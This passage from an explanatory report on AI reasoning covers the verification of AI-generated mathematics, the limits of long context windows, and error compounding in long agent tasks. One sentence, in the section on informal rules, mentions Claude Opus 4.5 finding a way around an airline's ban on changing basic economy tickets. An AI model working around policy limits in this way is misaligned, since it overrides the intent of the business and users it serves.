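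OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised 14 more. Those 17 are 2.4% of the total, but this isn't an error rate, because some of the revisions were minor and almost nobody had read most of the manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant, and only one of the 30 had a Lean proof.

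By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

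Reading the other 58% will take a long time. One mathematician told a colleague that a paper on one of his favourite problems was so unintelligible that he would have binned it as a journal editor. The colleague, writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and its answer described at least one high-profile result as "a serious hallucination". That answer doesn't establish whether the result is wrong, because a language model can wrongly reject a proof as easily as wrongly accept one.

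A Lean proof can leave the argument in the accompanying paper unchecked. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean code didn't match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, so the theorem is probably correct.

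### The Riemann Hypothesis

The most thorough check so far came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. It states that every zero has real part ½, apart from those at the negative even numbers. Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code, without a version that a person could read.

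Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result a day later, after four checks:

- Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in his code was exactly Mathlib's statement.
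- Several proof checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The last check guards against bugs in Lean, since different programs are unlikely to share the same bug. The checkers also worked on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere with them. Sutherland found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). This rules out an unproved assumption added by the code.

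Software did three of these checks almost entirely, but the first depended on people who understood the mathematics. They could make that check because the statement is short and the definitions behind it were already in common use. They would have had much less reason for confidence if an AI had written both the statement and the proof.

Mathematicians can be more certain that this theorem is true than they usually are about a new result, while knowing far less about why. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, who was "super excited" but noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. Alpöge has admitted that he isn't an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

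### Whether this vindicates neurosymbolic AI

Some neurosymbolic researchers, who want to combine neural networks with explicit rules and logic, see the success of tools as proof that they were right. In July 2025 Gary Marcus argued that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated the approach, because both models did better when they could run code. Belle also counts AlphaProof as a hybrid, in which the symbolic part enforces valid logic and the neural part guides the search.

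On that broad definition, the neurosymbolic camp has a strong case. The best evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic, which have some of the most capable language models in the world, both used Lean when they needed others to believe a result.

Artur d'Avila Garcez, a computer scientist at City St George's, University of London, asks for considerably more than a model that can call a program. d’Avila Garcez (2025), in *AI beyond ChatGPT*, describes a cycle:

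1. Extract explicit rules from a partly trained network.
2. Reason formally about those rules.
3. Build the resulting knowledge back into a smaller network, then continue training.

A network might learn from pictures of blocks that if A is larger than B and B is larger than C, then A is larger than C. Once the system has extracted this as a rule, it can apply the rule to numbers or planets without new examples. D'Avila Garcez sees the extra search that reasoning models do before answering as only a step in this direction. He hopes explicit rules will also let people inspect a network and impose safety requirements on it.

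Success with Python and Lean doesn't support this more ambitious programme, because nobody had to extract rules from the network to achieve it. Both languages existed long before today's models, which learned to use them from text and practice, much as people do. The 2025 Olympiad systems are the best evidence against needing such tools, since they wrote gold-medal proofs without a formal language.

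Some neurosymbolic predictions have also held up poorly. In an article for BCS, the British professional body for computing, d'Avila Garcez wrote after the release of GPT-5 that improvements were plateauing, but Tier 4 scores rose from about 5% to 97.6% in little more than a year. He mentioned Google's AlphaGeometry and DeepSeek's model compression as hints of the neurosymbolic approach, but called them first steps. Neither is an example of the whole cycle.

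Many AI researchers shared his doubts about scale. In a survey for a 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. The later results in mathematics don't refute these doubts, because mathematics is one field and the newer systems aren't just larger. Developers also trained them with reinforcement learning, often using programs to check the answers. A model that reasons in plain English may therefore have gained some of its skill from symbolic software that it no longer uses.

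Neurosymbolic researchers seem right that dependable reasoning needs exact software, at least for checking. They haven't shown that the software must be inside the network or change how the network represents rules. A general model with ordinary tools is ahead for now. A system built on d'Avila Garcez's cycle could change that by performing as well with much less training data or by handling new rules more reliably.

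### Where there are no formal rules

These methods work so well in mathematics partly because mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof. Belle points out that competition mathematics is a constrained domain, with well-defined rules and solutions that a program can verify, and that the approach is harder to extend to less formal problems.

Suppose the heating grant also required "genuine hardship". The model could add a variable H for hardship, and the solver would apply it without error. But someone would still have to decide whether Mrs Hale's circumstances count. If the model decides, nothing checks the most important step in the case, even though a formal proof follows it.

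Wrong facts cause a similar problem. The solver takes it as given that Mrs Hale has £30,000 in savings. If the model misread that figure from a bank statement, the solver's conclusion can follow logically from its inputs and still be wrong. A proof checker can't supply missing facts, such as a retired land surveyor's birthday, because no set of axioms implies them.

Even complete rules may not capture what their author wanted. A solver given the airline's policy would have approved Claude Opus 4.5's way around the ban on changing basic economy tickets, whether or not the airline meant to allow it.

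## Inputs longer than a model can reliably use

A 300-page book is about 100,000 tokens, and several leading models now accept ten times as much. The 300-page contract therefore fits easily in their context windows, but a model may still miss the price change on page 212. This is partly because of attention, the step in which the network moves information from one position in a text to another.

### How attention works and what it costs

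For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far, and each comparison gives a score. If the scores are s₁ to sₙ, token j gets the weight

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

The network then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. When the model is about to write the contract price, the tokens on page 212 should have high scores and get most of the weight.

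In every layer, the network scores each token against every earlier token. An input of 100,000 tokens has about 5 billion such pairs, and an input of a million has about 500 billion. According to an article reposted by SoylentNews, this amount of computation is a major reason why the big developers have mostly stopped at windows of a million tokens.

Long inputs also require a lot of memory. A model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new one, and the memory this takes grows in proportion to the input. *100M Token Context Windows*, a post announcing a rival design, estimates that Llama 3.1 405B would need 638 high-end H100 chips per user just to hold the keys and values for 100 million tokens. That is about six chips per million tokens.

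Long inputs also dilute attention. Suppose the one relevant token scores 10 and the others score 0. The relevant token gets 96% of the attention weight among 1,000 tokens, 18% among 100,000 and 2% among a million. A higher score would fix this, but the score required rises with the logarithm of the length, and a model trained on shorter texts may not have learned to produce scores that high.

Attention scores carry little information about word order, so the network also needs a code for each token's position. Some models learn a separate list of numbers for each position, so one trained on 4,000 positions has learned nothing about position 4,001. Many newer models instead rotate the queries and keys by angles that grow with position, so that a score depends on the distance between two tokens. Distances longer than any in training produce combinations of angles that the network hasn't learned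 to handle. Developers can slow the rotation, so that a distance of 100,000 tokens looks more like one of 25,000.

*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B with and without such an adjustment, called YaRN, on counting records in long texts. The model's original context length was 32,768 tokens. Without YaRN, on texts of 100,000 tokens with only one record to count, it was right in 22 of 30 trials when it answered directly and 14 of 30 when it first wrote a chain of thought. Twelve of those 30 chains reached the output limit, nine of them while repeating phrases. With YaRN, the chain of thought improved average accuracy at every length.

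### Advertised, usable and unlimited length

Advertised context windows have grown from 2,048 tokens for GPT-3 in 2020 to a million for several models in early 2026, according to aicentral's *The Context Window*. Meta claims ten million for Llama 4 Scout, but aicentral's *The million token models* mentions independent tests in which the model's recall declined beyond one million.

A model's usable input length is the longest input it can handle accurately, and it depends on the task. The same model may find a phone number in a million tokens but fail to add up a column of numbers in 50,000. A single figure for "effective context" therefore means little without a description of the test that produced it.

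Neither figure covers an input that never stops growing, such as the records of a company that stays in business. For such an input, the important difference is between a machine with a fixed amount of memory and one that can write to outside storage. A memory of b bits can be in at most 2ᵇ states. If more than 2ᵇ texts are possible, at least two leave the machine in the same state, and it must treat them alike from then on, however it was trained.

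The table shows what each machine can do in principle on inputs of any length.

| Task | Fixed memory | Storage that grows |
|---|---|---|
| Follow five cups through a list of swaps | Yes | Yes |
| Report the latest price, if prices have at most ten digits | Yes | Yes |
| Count the invoices exactly | No, the total needs ever more digits | Yes |
| Check whether the second half of a text repeats the first | No | Yes |
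| List every pair of statements that contradict each other | No | Yes, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the length |

A language model alone has a fixed amount of memory, because its weights and context window are finite. An ordinary computer combines a small processor with a large memory, and a model with a file it can read and write has a similar arrangement. Such a model could in principle carry out any computation that a computer can, though a given model might make mistakes in doing so.

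### Finding one sentence

In the early tests, models had to retrieve a fact hidden in a long text. In 2023 *Lost in the Middle* varied the position of the useful passage among other documents. Models did best when it was near the beginning or the end, and aicentral reports that performance could fall by more than 30% when it was in the middle. *General Decision Models* (2026) found the same pattern in two recent Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, at lengths of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

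RULER (2024) extended the planted-sentence test to 13 tasks, with several kinds of hidden item and some questions about the whole text. Frontier models now get close to the maximum score on it. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) explains that such tests are easy because the planted sentence is unrelated to the surrounding text and so stands out, and because the evidence is never longer than that sentence.

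The question also tends to share words with the sentence. NoLiMa, a test from 2025, removes this overlap. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the text has a character called Yuki who lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model must use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden to identify the sentence as relevant.

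Small models do badly with long inputs. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7% on the NoLiMa benchmark at 4,000 tokens and 17.2% at 32,000. On a more ordinary question-answering task, its score fell only from 86.4% to 77.0%. The paper's remedy, which adjusts the position codes to suit the question, raised the NoLiMa score at 32,000 tokens to 29.1%.

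The surrounding text also affects how well models perform. *UNREAL* (2026) kept the right passage in the input and compared two kinds of filler. Passages that a search program had picked as relevant lowered NoLiMa scores more than random passages did, and the gap widened as the amount of filler grew. Real archives contain many near-matches, such as 40 contracts with the same supplier, so tests with random filler probably overstate how well models would perform on them.

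### Recalling several items

MRCR is harder because the items resemble one another. For example, a long conversation may contain eight poems on the same subject, and the model must reproduce the third. All the scores below are the developers' own and are for the version with eight items.

| Model | Input length in tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 128,000 | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 1 million | 26.3% |
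| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 1 million | 76% |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% |

The first three figures come from Buntz (2026), *Claude Opus 4.6 targets research workflows with 1M-token context window*. They show that the advertised window is a poor guide to how much input a model can reliably use, since Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.6 both accept a million tokens. The GPT-5.4 score comes from a blog post, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), and the last two come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra also scored 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, and the programmer Simon Willison thought OpenAI might have solved one of the lasting problems with long inputs.

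That seems fair for recall, but progress has been uneven. The article on SoylentNews gives 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.7, a later model than Opus 4.6, though the settings may have differed.

### Combining many passages

Answering a question about a whole text takes more than recall. In the GraphWalks test, a model is given a list of the links in a large network and must follow them outwards from one point, so each step depends on having found the right links in the step before. In May 2026, LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* ranked Claude Mythos Preview first on inputs above 128,000 tokens with 80.0%, followed by Opus 4.6 with 61.5% and GPT-5.5 with 45.4%.

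AA-LCR has 100 questions about sets of real documents, such as company reports and legal papers. The answers don't appear in any one passage. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test in August 2025, models' scores ranged from 14.0% to 69.3%, and OpenAI's o3 scored highest. In the mid-November 2026 copy of Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*, Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, leads with 88.7%. The document sets contain at most about 100,000 tokens, a tenth of what many models accept.

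Scores drop sharply when the answer has to be complete. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* uses long, fragmented medical records of the kind insurers review. A response passes if it includes everything it should and contradicts nothing in the record. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best pass rate in late November 2026, at 43.9%.

The best accuracy score was much higher, at 98.9% for GPT-6.2 Sol, but no model in the ranking did well on both accuracy and completeness. GPT-6.2 Sol wasn't among the top three for passing, which implies it left something out of more than half its responses. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the best completeness score, 64.8%, but passed only 41.7% of the time, so nearly a quarter of its responses were complete but contradicted the record.

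Models have similar trouble with engineering and financial documents. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) reports results on 100 tasks with a median length of 87,000 tokens. In July 2026 the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, met every criterion on 30.7% of them. The test includes only tasks that at least two frontier models had failed, so the failure rate isn't typical. Recurring mistakes include misreading charts, ignoring footnotes and relying on evidence that a later passage supersedes, as in the contract price example.

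Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, explain these differences by how much work a question requires as the input grows:

- **A planted sentence** takes about the same work at any length, because there is still only one sentence to find.
- **OOLONG** gives the model a long list of questions to sort by type and then asks about the totals. Nearly every line matters, so doubling the list doubles the work.
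- **OOLONG-Pairs** asks which pairs of entries satisfy a condition. Doubling the list quadruples the work.

GPT-5 was good at finding planted sentences throughout its window of 272,000 tokens, but it scored 44.0% on OOLONG with 131,000 tokens and 0.1% on OOLONG-Pairs with only 32,000. Small errors also add up when a task depends on every line, as the Tower of Hanoi does. GPT-5 is now old, but *Trained Agentic Context Management* still described the synthetic part of OOLONG as unsaturated in October 2026.

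### Which procedures extend to longer inputs

A person who can check a short list can check a long one in the same way. A transformer only sometimes learns a procedure that also works on longer inputs, and theorists have become fairly good at predicting when it will.

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The models could tell whether a longer string had more 1s than 0s, but not whether it had an odd or even number of 1s. They could copy a longer string only if no symbol occurred twice. All the tasks belong to TC⁰, so the depth limit on a single pass doesn't explain the failures.

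The researchers' prediction rests on C-RASP, a very small programming language. A C-RASP program can count the positions at which something is true, add, subtract and compare the counts, and combine the answers with "and" and "not". In the extended version it can also look at nearby positions or at every k-th position. The program for the first task is short:

1. Count the 1s so far.
2. Count the 0s so far.
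3. Answer "yes" if the first count is larger.

These steps work at any length. C-RASP has no operation that tests whether a count is odd, and Huang and colleagues prove that no C-RASP program can do this.

Copying shows why repetition makes a task harder. To copy CAT, a model can find the letter it has just written and output whatever follows it in the original. In BANANA, the letter A is followed by N twice and by nothing the third time, so this rule no longer gives one answer. The model would have to keep track of its place in the string.

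Huang and colleagues study an idealised training method that, for each length n, picks the simplest transformer that is right on every input of length up to n/2. They prove that if the task has a C-RASP program, then once n is large enough, the chosen transformer is also right on every input of length up to n.

They also prove a limit on the procedures that this method reliably learns. If the input is split into two halves of length N, these procedures need to carry only about C × log N bits from the first half to the second, where C doesn't depend on N. That is enough for a count, because a number up to a million takes 20 bits. An arbitrary string of a million letters takes about 4.7 million bits, so these procedures can't copy it. They also can't add two numbers of arbitrary length.

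The prediction held for 17 simple formal languages. The researchers found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that none exist for the other four, and transformers handled inputs longer than those in training for exactly those 13. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) found the same split with training inputs up to length 200 and test inputs up to length 500.

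One of the four failures resembles the contract. The input consists of the letters a, b and e, where e means "nothing new", and the model must say whether the last letter other than e was b. The task takes one bit of memory. Transformers still make occasional errors when the run of e's is longer than in training. Older recurrent networks, which update a memory one symbol at a time, did well on all 17 languages.

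The theory doesn't show how long the training inputs need to be. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reports that no program can compute a sufficient length for every C-RASP task, although it calls C-RASP the most predictive framework known. The guarantees also assume perfect training, and Huang and colleagues covered only two simple ways of handling position, not the rotary encodings used in many current models. Writing out the steps also changes the task, as in the five cups example.

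### Remedies and what they discard

With **sparse attention**, the network compares each token with a limited number of earlier positions and ignores the rest, so it loses information if a skipped position turns out to matter. Choosing the positions can also take a lot of computation. According to the article on SoylentNews, DeepSeek's version still scores every query against every key to choose them, so the computation for that step grows with the square of the input length.

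The start-up Subquadratic claims to have avoided this. Its *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that the computation for both selection and attention grows only in proportion to input length, and that an attention layer needs 575 times less computation than usual at four million tokens. By the company's own figures, Savant starts its answer after 10 seconds with a million tokens and after 45 seconds with four million, which fits the claim of proportional growth. The company also reports an impressive 92.6% on RULER at four million tokens, but RULER mostly tests finding information in the input. On AA-LCR, it reports a score of 84.5%, four points below Kimi K3.

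**State-space models** replace the growing store of keys and values with a fixed-size memory, which they update after each token. Each token therefore takes the same amount of computation to read, however long the input is. But the model has to decide what to keep before it knows the question, and it can't recover what it overwrites. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal showed that the common versions can't track five cups through an arbitrarily long list of swaps either, because their updates are too simple. Hybrid models keep some layers of full attention, which restores exact recall, but the computation in those layers still grows with the square of the input's length.

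**Summarising** needs no change to the network. When the window is nearly full, the software has the model replace earlier text with a summary, a step developers call compaction. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* describes a feature that does this automatically. Summaries can lose information. OpenAI gives the example of a coding agent that, after several summaries, may no longer have the reason why an earlier fix failed.

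**Searchable notes** address that loss. In OpenAI's coding tool, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes from one window to the next and search the full text of earlier windows. The system keeps everything in storage, but the model may not search for the right thing. For example, a search for "Dresden" won't find a passage that mentions only the opera house. *UNREAL* found that reading selectively can still work better than reading everything on a set of long-input tasks.

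**Recursive language models**, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in December 2025, keep the input out of the window altogether:

1. The software stores the whole input as a variable in a Python session.
2. The model gets only the question and basic facts about the input, such as its length and first few words.
3. It writes code that searches the input, cuts it up and calls a language model on the pieces, in a loop if necessary.
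4. The code stores the results in other variables, and the model gets back only a short excerpt of anything it prints.
5. The loop ends when the code puts an answer in a variable reserved for it.

The third step is the important difference from an ordinary agent. A loop can make thousands of calls to a helper with two lines of code, whereas an agent that has to write out each request might make a few dozen.

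The researchers compared methods on GPT-5, with the cheaper GPT-5-mini answering the recursive calls. The first column of scores is for questions about 1,000 web documents totaling 6 to 11 million tokens.

| Method | Web documents | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the window | 0.0%, too long | 44.0% | 0.1% |
| Agent with keyword search | 51.0% | 38.0% | 24.7% |
| Repeated summaries | 70.5% | 46.0% | 0.1% |
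| Recursive model, one level of calls | 91.3% | 56.0% | 58.0% |
| Recursive model, three levels | 92.0% | 58.0% | 76.0% |

Recursion explains only part of the gains. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94.0% on the web documents when the researchers gave it the input as a file, so keeping the text outside the window was enough for that task. On OOLONG it was four points, or two questions out of 50, behind the recursive model. On OOLONG-Pairs it scored 4.8%, and the loops clearly accounted for the recursive model's advantage, though the test has only 20 questions.

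A recursive model can also save money by not reading all the text. It answered the web questions for $0.99 on average, compared with an estimated $1.50 to $2.75 for having GPT-5-mini read everything once. But it chooses what to read by guessing which keywords matter, so like any search, it can miss relevant text. Some runs cost far more than the average, and a weaker model, Qwen3-Coder, often wrote faulty code. Qwen3-Coder's score on OOLONG fell from 48.0% with one level of calls to 32.0% with three.

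Training helps with these problems and may avoid the difficulty of generalizing to longer inputs. Zhang and colleagues trained a small recursive model on inputs of 64,000 tokens with two hidden items, and its performance also improved on inputs of a million tokens with eight hidden items. Each call processes a short text, so a longer input mostly requires more calls. But *Trained Agentic Context Management* found limits to a similar approach. Its model, trained on documents of up to 14,000 tokens, matched GPT-5.4 on OOLONG's synthetic tasks above 40,000 tokens, but above 160,000 it faced conditions unlike those in its training. On another task, it learned to combine partial results in a way that lost information as the documents grew.

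### Counting contradictions in ten million tokens

Suppose a water company has an archive of 1,000 reports, each 10,000 tokens long, and wants to count the pairs of statements that contradict each other. For example, one report gives the height of the Corrie Dam as 41 metres, and another from the same year gives 44. Each report contains 50 factual claims, so the archive has 50,000 claims and about 1.25 billion pairs. Suppose 500 of those pairs are contradictions, spread evenly over the archive.

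A model with a million-token context window has to read the archive in ten parts. Even if it reads each part perfectly, only about 50 of the contradictions have both statements in the same part.

Summaries hardly help the system find the other 450 contradictions. If the model reduces each part to 10,000 tokens and a claim takes 20, the summary has room for 500 of the part's 5,000 claims, or one in ten. Both halves of a contradiction therefore survive about one time in a hundred, so the system finds four or five more, for a total of about 55. Choosing better claims is difficult because "41 metres" doesn't look important until the model reads the report that gives 44 metres. A summary with all 50,000 claims would take a million tokens and fill the whole window.

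A recursive model can write a program for the job:

1. For each report, call a model to list its claims, each with its subject, date and source passage.
2. Sort the claims by subject.
3. For each subject, call a model to compare the claims in pairs.
4. Add up the contradictions.

If the 50,000 claims concern 10,000 subjects, with five claims each, there are ten pairs per subject and 100,000 pairs in all. Sorting the claims by subject makes comparing them affordable. At 25 cents per million tokens, the rate used in the estimate for GPT-5-mini, reading the archive once costs $2.50. Comparing all 1.25 billion possible pairs, at 80 tokens a pair, would cost $25,000.

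The program adds correctly, but errors in the calls carry into its total. If the first step catches 95% of the claims, it catches both statements in about 451 of the 500 contradictions. About 90,000 harmless pairs also remain. If the model wrongly flags 1% of them, it adds 900 false contradictions, bringing the total to about 1,350, nearly three times the true number. Checking every flagged pair again would cut the false ones to about nine, provided that the second check's mistakes are unrelated to the first's and it doesn't reject real contradictions.

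Each flagged pair comes with its two source passages, so an engineer can check them and settle the height of the dam. Contradictions the program misses are harder to find. If one report calls the dam "the Corrie" and another "the upper barrier", the sorting step may put the two heights under different subjects, so no model call compares them.

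## How errors add up over long tasks

The program that searches the water company's archive calls a model thousands of times, and any call can go wrong. So can any token in a long chain of thought. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when he made the argument, thinks this dooms language models. On a slide from a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) supposes that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

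P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

Small errors add up over a long task, as they do over the moves in the Tower of Hanoi. If 1% of steps fail, all 100 steps of a task succeed 37% of the time, and all 1,000 steps of a longer one succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun adds on his slide that this is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He repeated the claim at New York University in September 2025, according to PPC Land.

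### What the formula assumes

The algebra is correct, as *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) grants. What needs testing is whether errors in real systems are independent and impossible to undo. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

The formula requires the risk of error to be the same at every step, but it doesn't require errors to be independent. The chance of getting through n steps is always the product of the terms 1 − eᵢ, where eᵢ is the risk of an error at step i given no earlier errors. If that risk starts at 1% and falls in proportion to 1/i, a task of 1,000 steps succeeds 93% of the time. Something like this could happen in a proof, where choosing an approach is risky and the later lines are routine.

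Many errors are also harmless. A clumsy phrase or a pointless search doesn't make the final answer wrong, so e is much lower than the rate of mistakes a reader would notice. If a model writes 20,000 tokens per problem and gets 90% of the problems right, a constant e would have to be about 1 in 190,000 per token.

Models also repair some errors. In a chain of thought, a model can write a wrong answer, notice the mistake and replace it. Suppose a model that is on track goes wrong with probability e at each step, and a model that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability r. The share of runs on track, p, settles where as many runs go wrong as recover:

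p × e = (1 − p) × r, so p = r/(e + r)

If e is 1% and r is 10%, about 91% of runs are on track after a thousand steps, and the same is true after a million. LeCun's formula is the special case where r is zero.

Some errors can't be corrected, so their r is zero. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file can't recover it by reasoning further. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an irreversible error, an agent will get through a 10,000-step task without one only 37% of the time. LeCun's argument therefore holds for irreversible errors, and how much it matters depends on how rare they are.

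### Errors that cause more errors

Models can also do worse than the formula predicts, because one error can make later errors more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the knowledge and the plan for a long task, so that they only had to carry it out. The models made more mistakes when the context contained their own earlier mistakes. Training models to continue documents may contribute to this, since a text with several wrong sums probably contains more.

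Larger models had the same problem, but letting a model think before answering reduced it. Sinha and colleagues also point out that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. By LeCun's formula, a model that is right on 99% of steps has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps. Raising its accuracy to 99.9%, which would add less than one percentage point to its score on a test of single steps, increases that length to 693 steps.

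Hiding a model's earlier reasoning from it can stop old mistakes from causing new ones. In a method that *LEAD* (2026) calls atomic decomposition, each call to the model receives only the current state of a puzzle and returns one move and the resulting state. But a call that receives a wrong state has no way to detect the error, so most chances to correct it are lost.

### Splitting a task and voting on each step

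Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, combined this kind of splitting with voting. Theirs was the system that made over a million Tower of Hanoi moves without an error. Twenty disks take 1,048,575 moves, and for each one the system does the following:

1. It asks several separate calls for the next step.
2. It discards responses that show signs of trouble.
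3. It keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of the others.

To see why this works, suppose each call is independently right with probability p, and every wrong call proposes the same wrong move, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right move k ahead. Swap the right and wrong votes, and the wrong move ends k ahead instead. The first sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. Every winning sequence has a mirror image, so the same ratio holds overall:

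P(right move wins) / P(wrong move wins) = (p/(1 − p))ᵏ

The table applies this to calls that are right 99% of the time.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of completing 20 disks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Requiring the winning answer to lead by four votes takes only about four calls per move, because the calls nearly always agree. Each vote added to the required lead makes errors 99 times rarer, so even a much longer task needs a lead only a few votes larger.

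The calculation fails if the calls tend to make the same error. Suppose that in one position in 10,000, every call has a 60% chance of proposing the same wrong move. With a required lead of four votes, the odds are 5 to 1 that the wrong move wins. Requiring a lead of ten raises the odds to 58 to 1, so more voting makes the result worse. The full puzzle would contain about 105 such positions and would almost certainly fail, although the model's average accuracy would hardly have changed.

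### Time horizons and half-lives

Most long tasks don't divide into a million small questions with matching answers. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures agents on software tasks that take people from seconds to many hours. It times skilled people on most of the tasks, runs each agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people take. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

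The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, and the agent may need much less time than a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because people could split them up. METR is thinking of long tasks such as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

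In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simple explanation for METR's results. An agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, so its success rate decays like a radioactive substance:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

Here S(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes a day's work half the time completes two days' work a quarter of the time. The horizon for 80% success follows from the same formula:

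T₈₀ = T₅₀ × ln 0.8/ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 × T₅₀

A constant failure rate would arise if a long task were a chain of subtasks and failing any one of them failed the whole task. Ord takes the fit between this pattern and agents' results as indirect evidence that agents recover poorly from mistakes. People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but they actually succeeded more than 20% of the time. People may be better at correcting themselves, or the average may combine strong and weak workers.

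*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers a different explanation that fits about as well. It treats a task's length like a chess opponent's rating, so a longer task is a stronger opponent rather than a longer chain of steps. In the simplest version, the chance of success on a task of length t is T₅₀/(T₅₀ + t), where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

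### Why Claude Opus 4.5 missed the prediction

The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, fitted both explanations well. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original suite. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes from that figure, but METR reported 27 minutes.

| | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 |
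|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 0.32 | 19 min | 93 min |
| Length as a rating | 0.25 | 15 min | 72 min |
| Falling failure rate | 0.15 | 9 min | 44 min |
| METR's curve | 0.25 and 0.09 | 15 min | 27 min |

The falling rate comes from an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who added a parameter for how the risk changes during a task. Ord accepted this analysis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and gave up the constant rate. Opus 4.5 still puzzled him, because Hamilton's estimate of the parameter was about the same for it as for other agents.

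METR's method explains part of the gap. METR doesn't observe either horizon directly, but reads both off one fitted curve,

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success, α reflects the agent's ability and β is the slope. Working backwards from the two horizons, the odds of success halve with each doubling of task length for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but fall by only a third for Opus 4.5. If a new model solves more long tasks and no more short ones, the fitted curve gets flatter. This can lower the 80% horizon even though the model hasn't become worse at anything, as METR (2026) acknowledges in a note on the measure's limitations.

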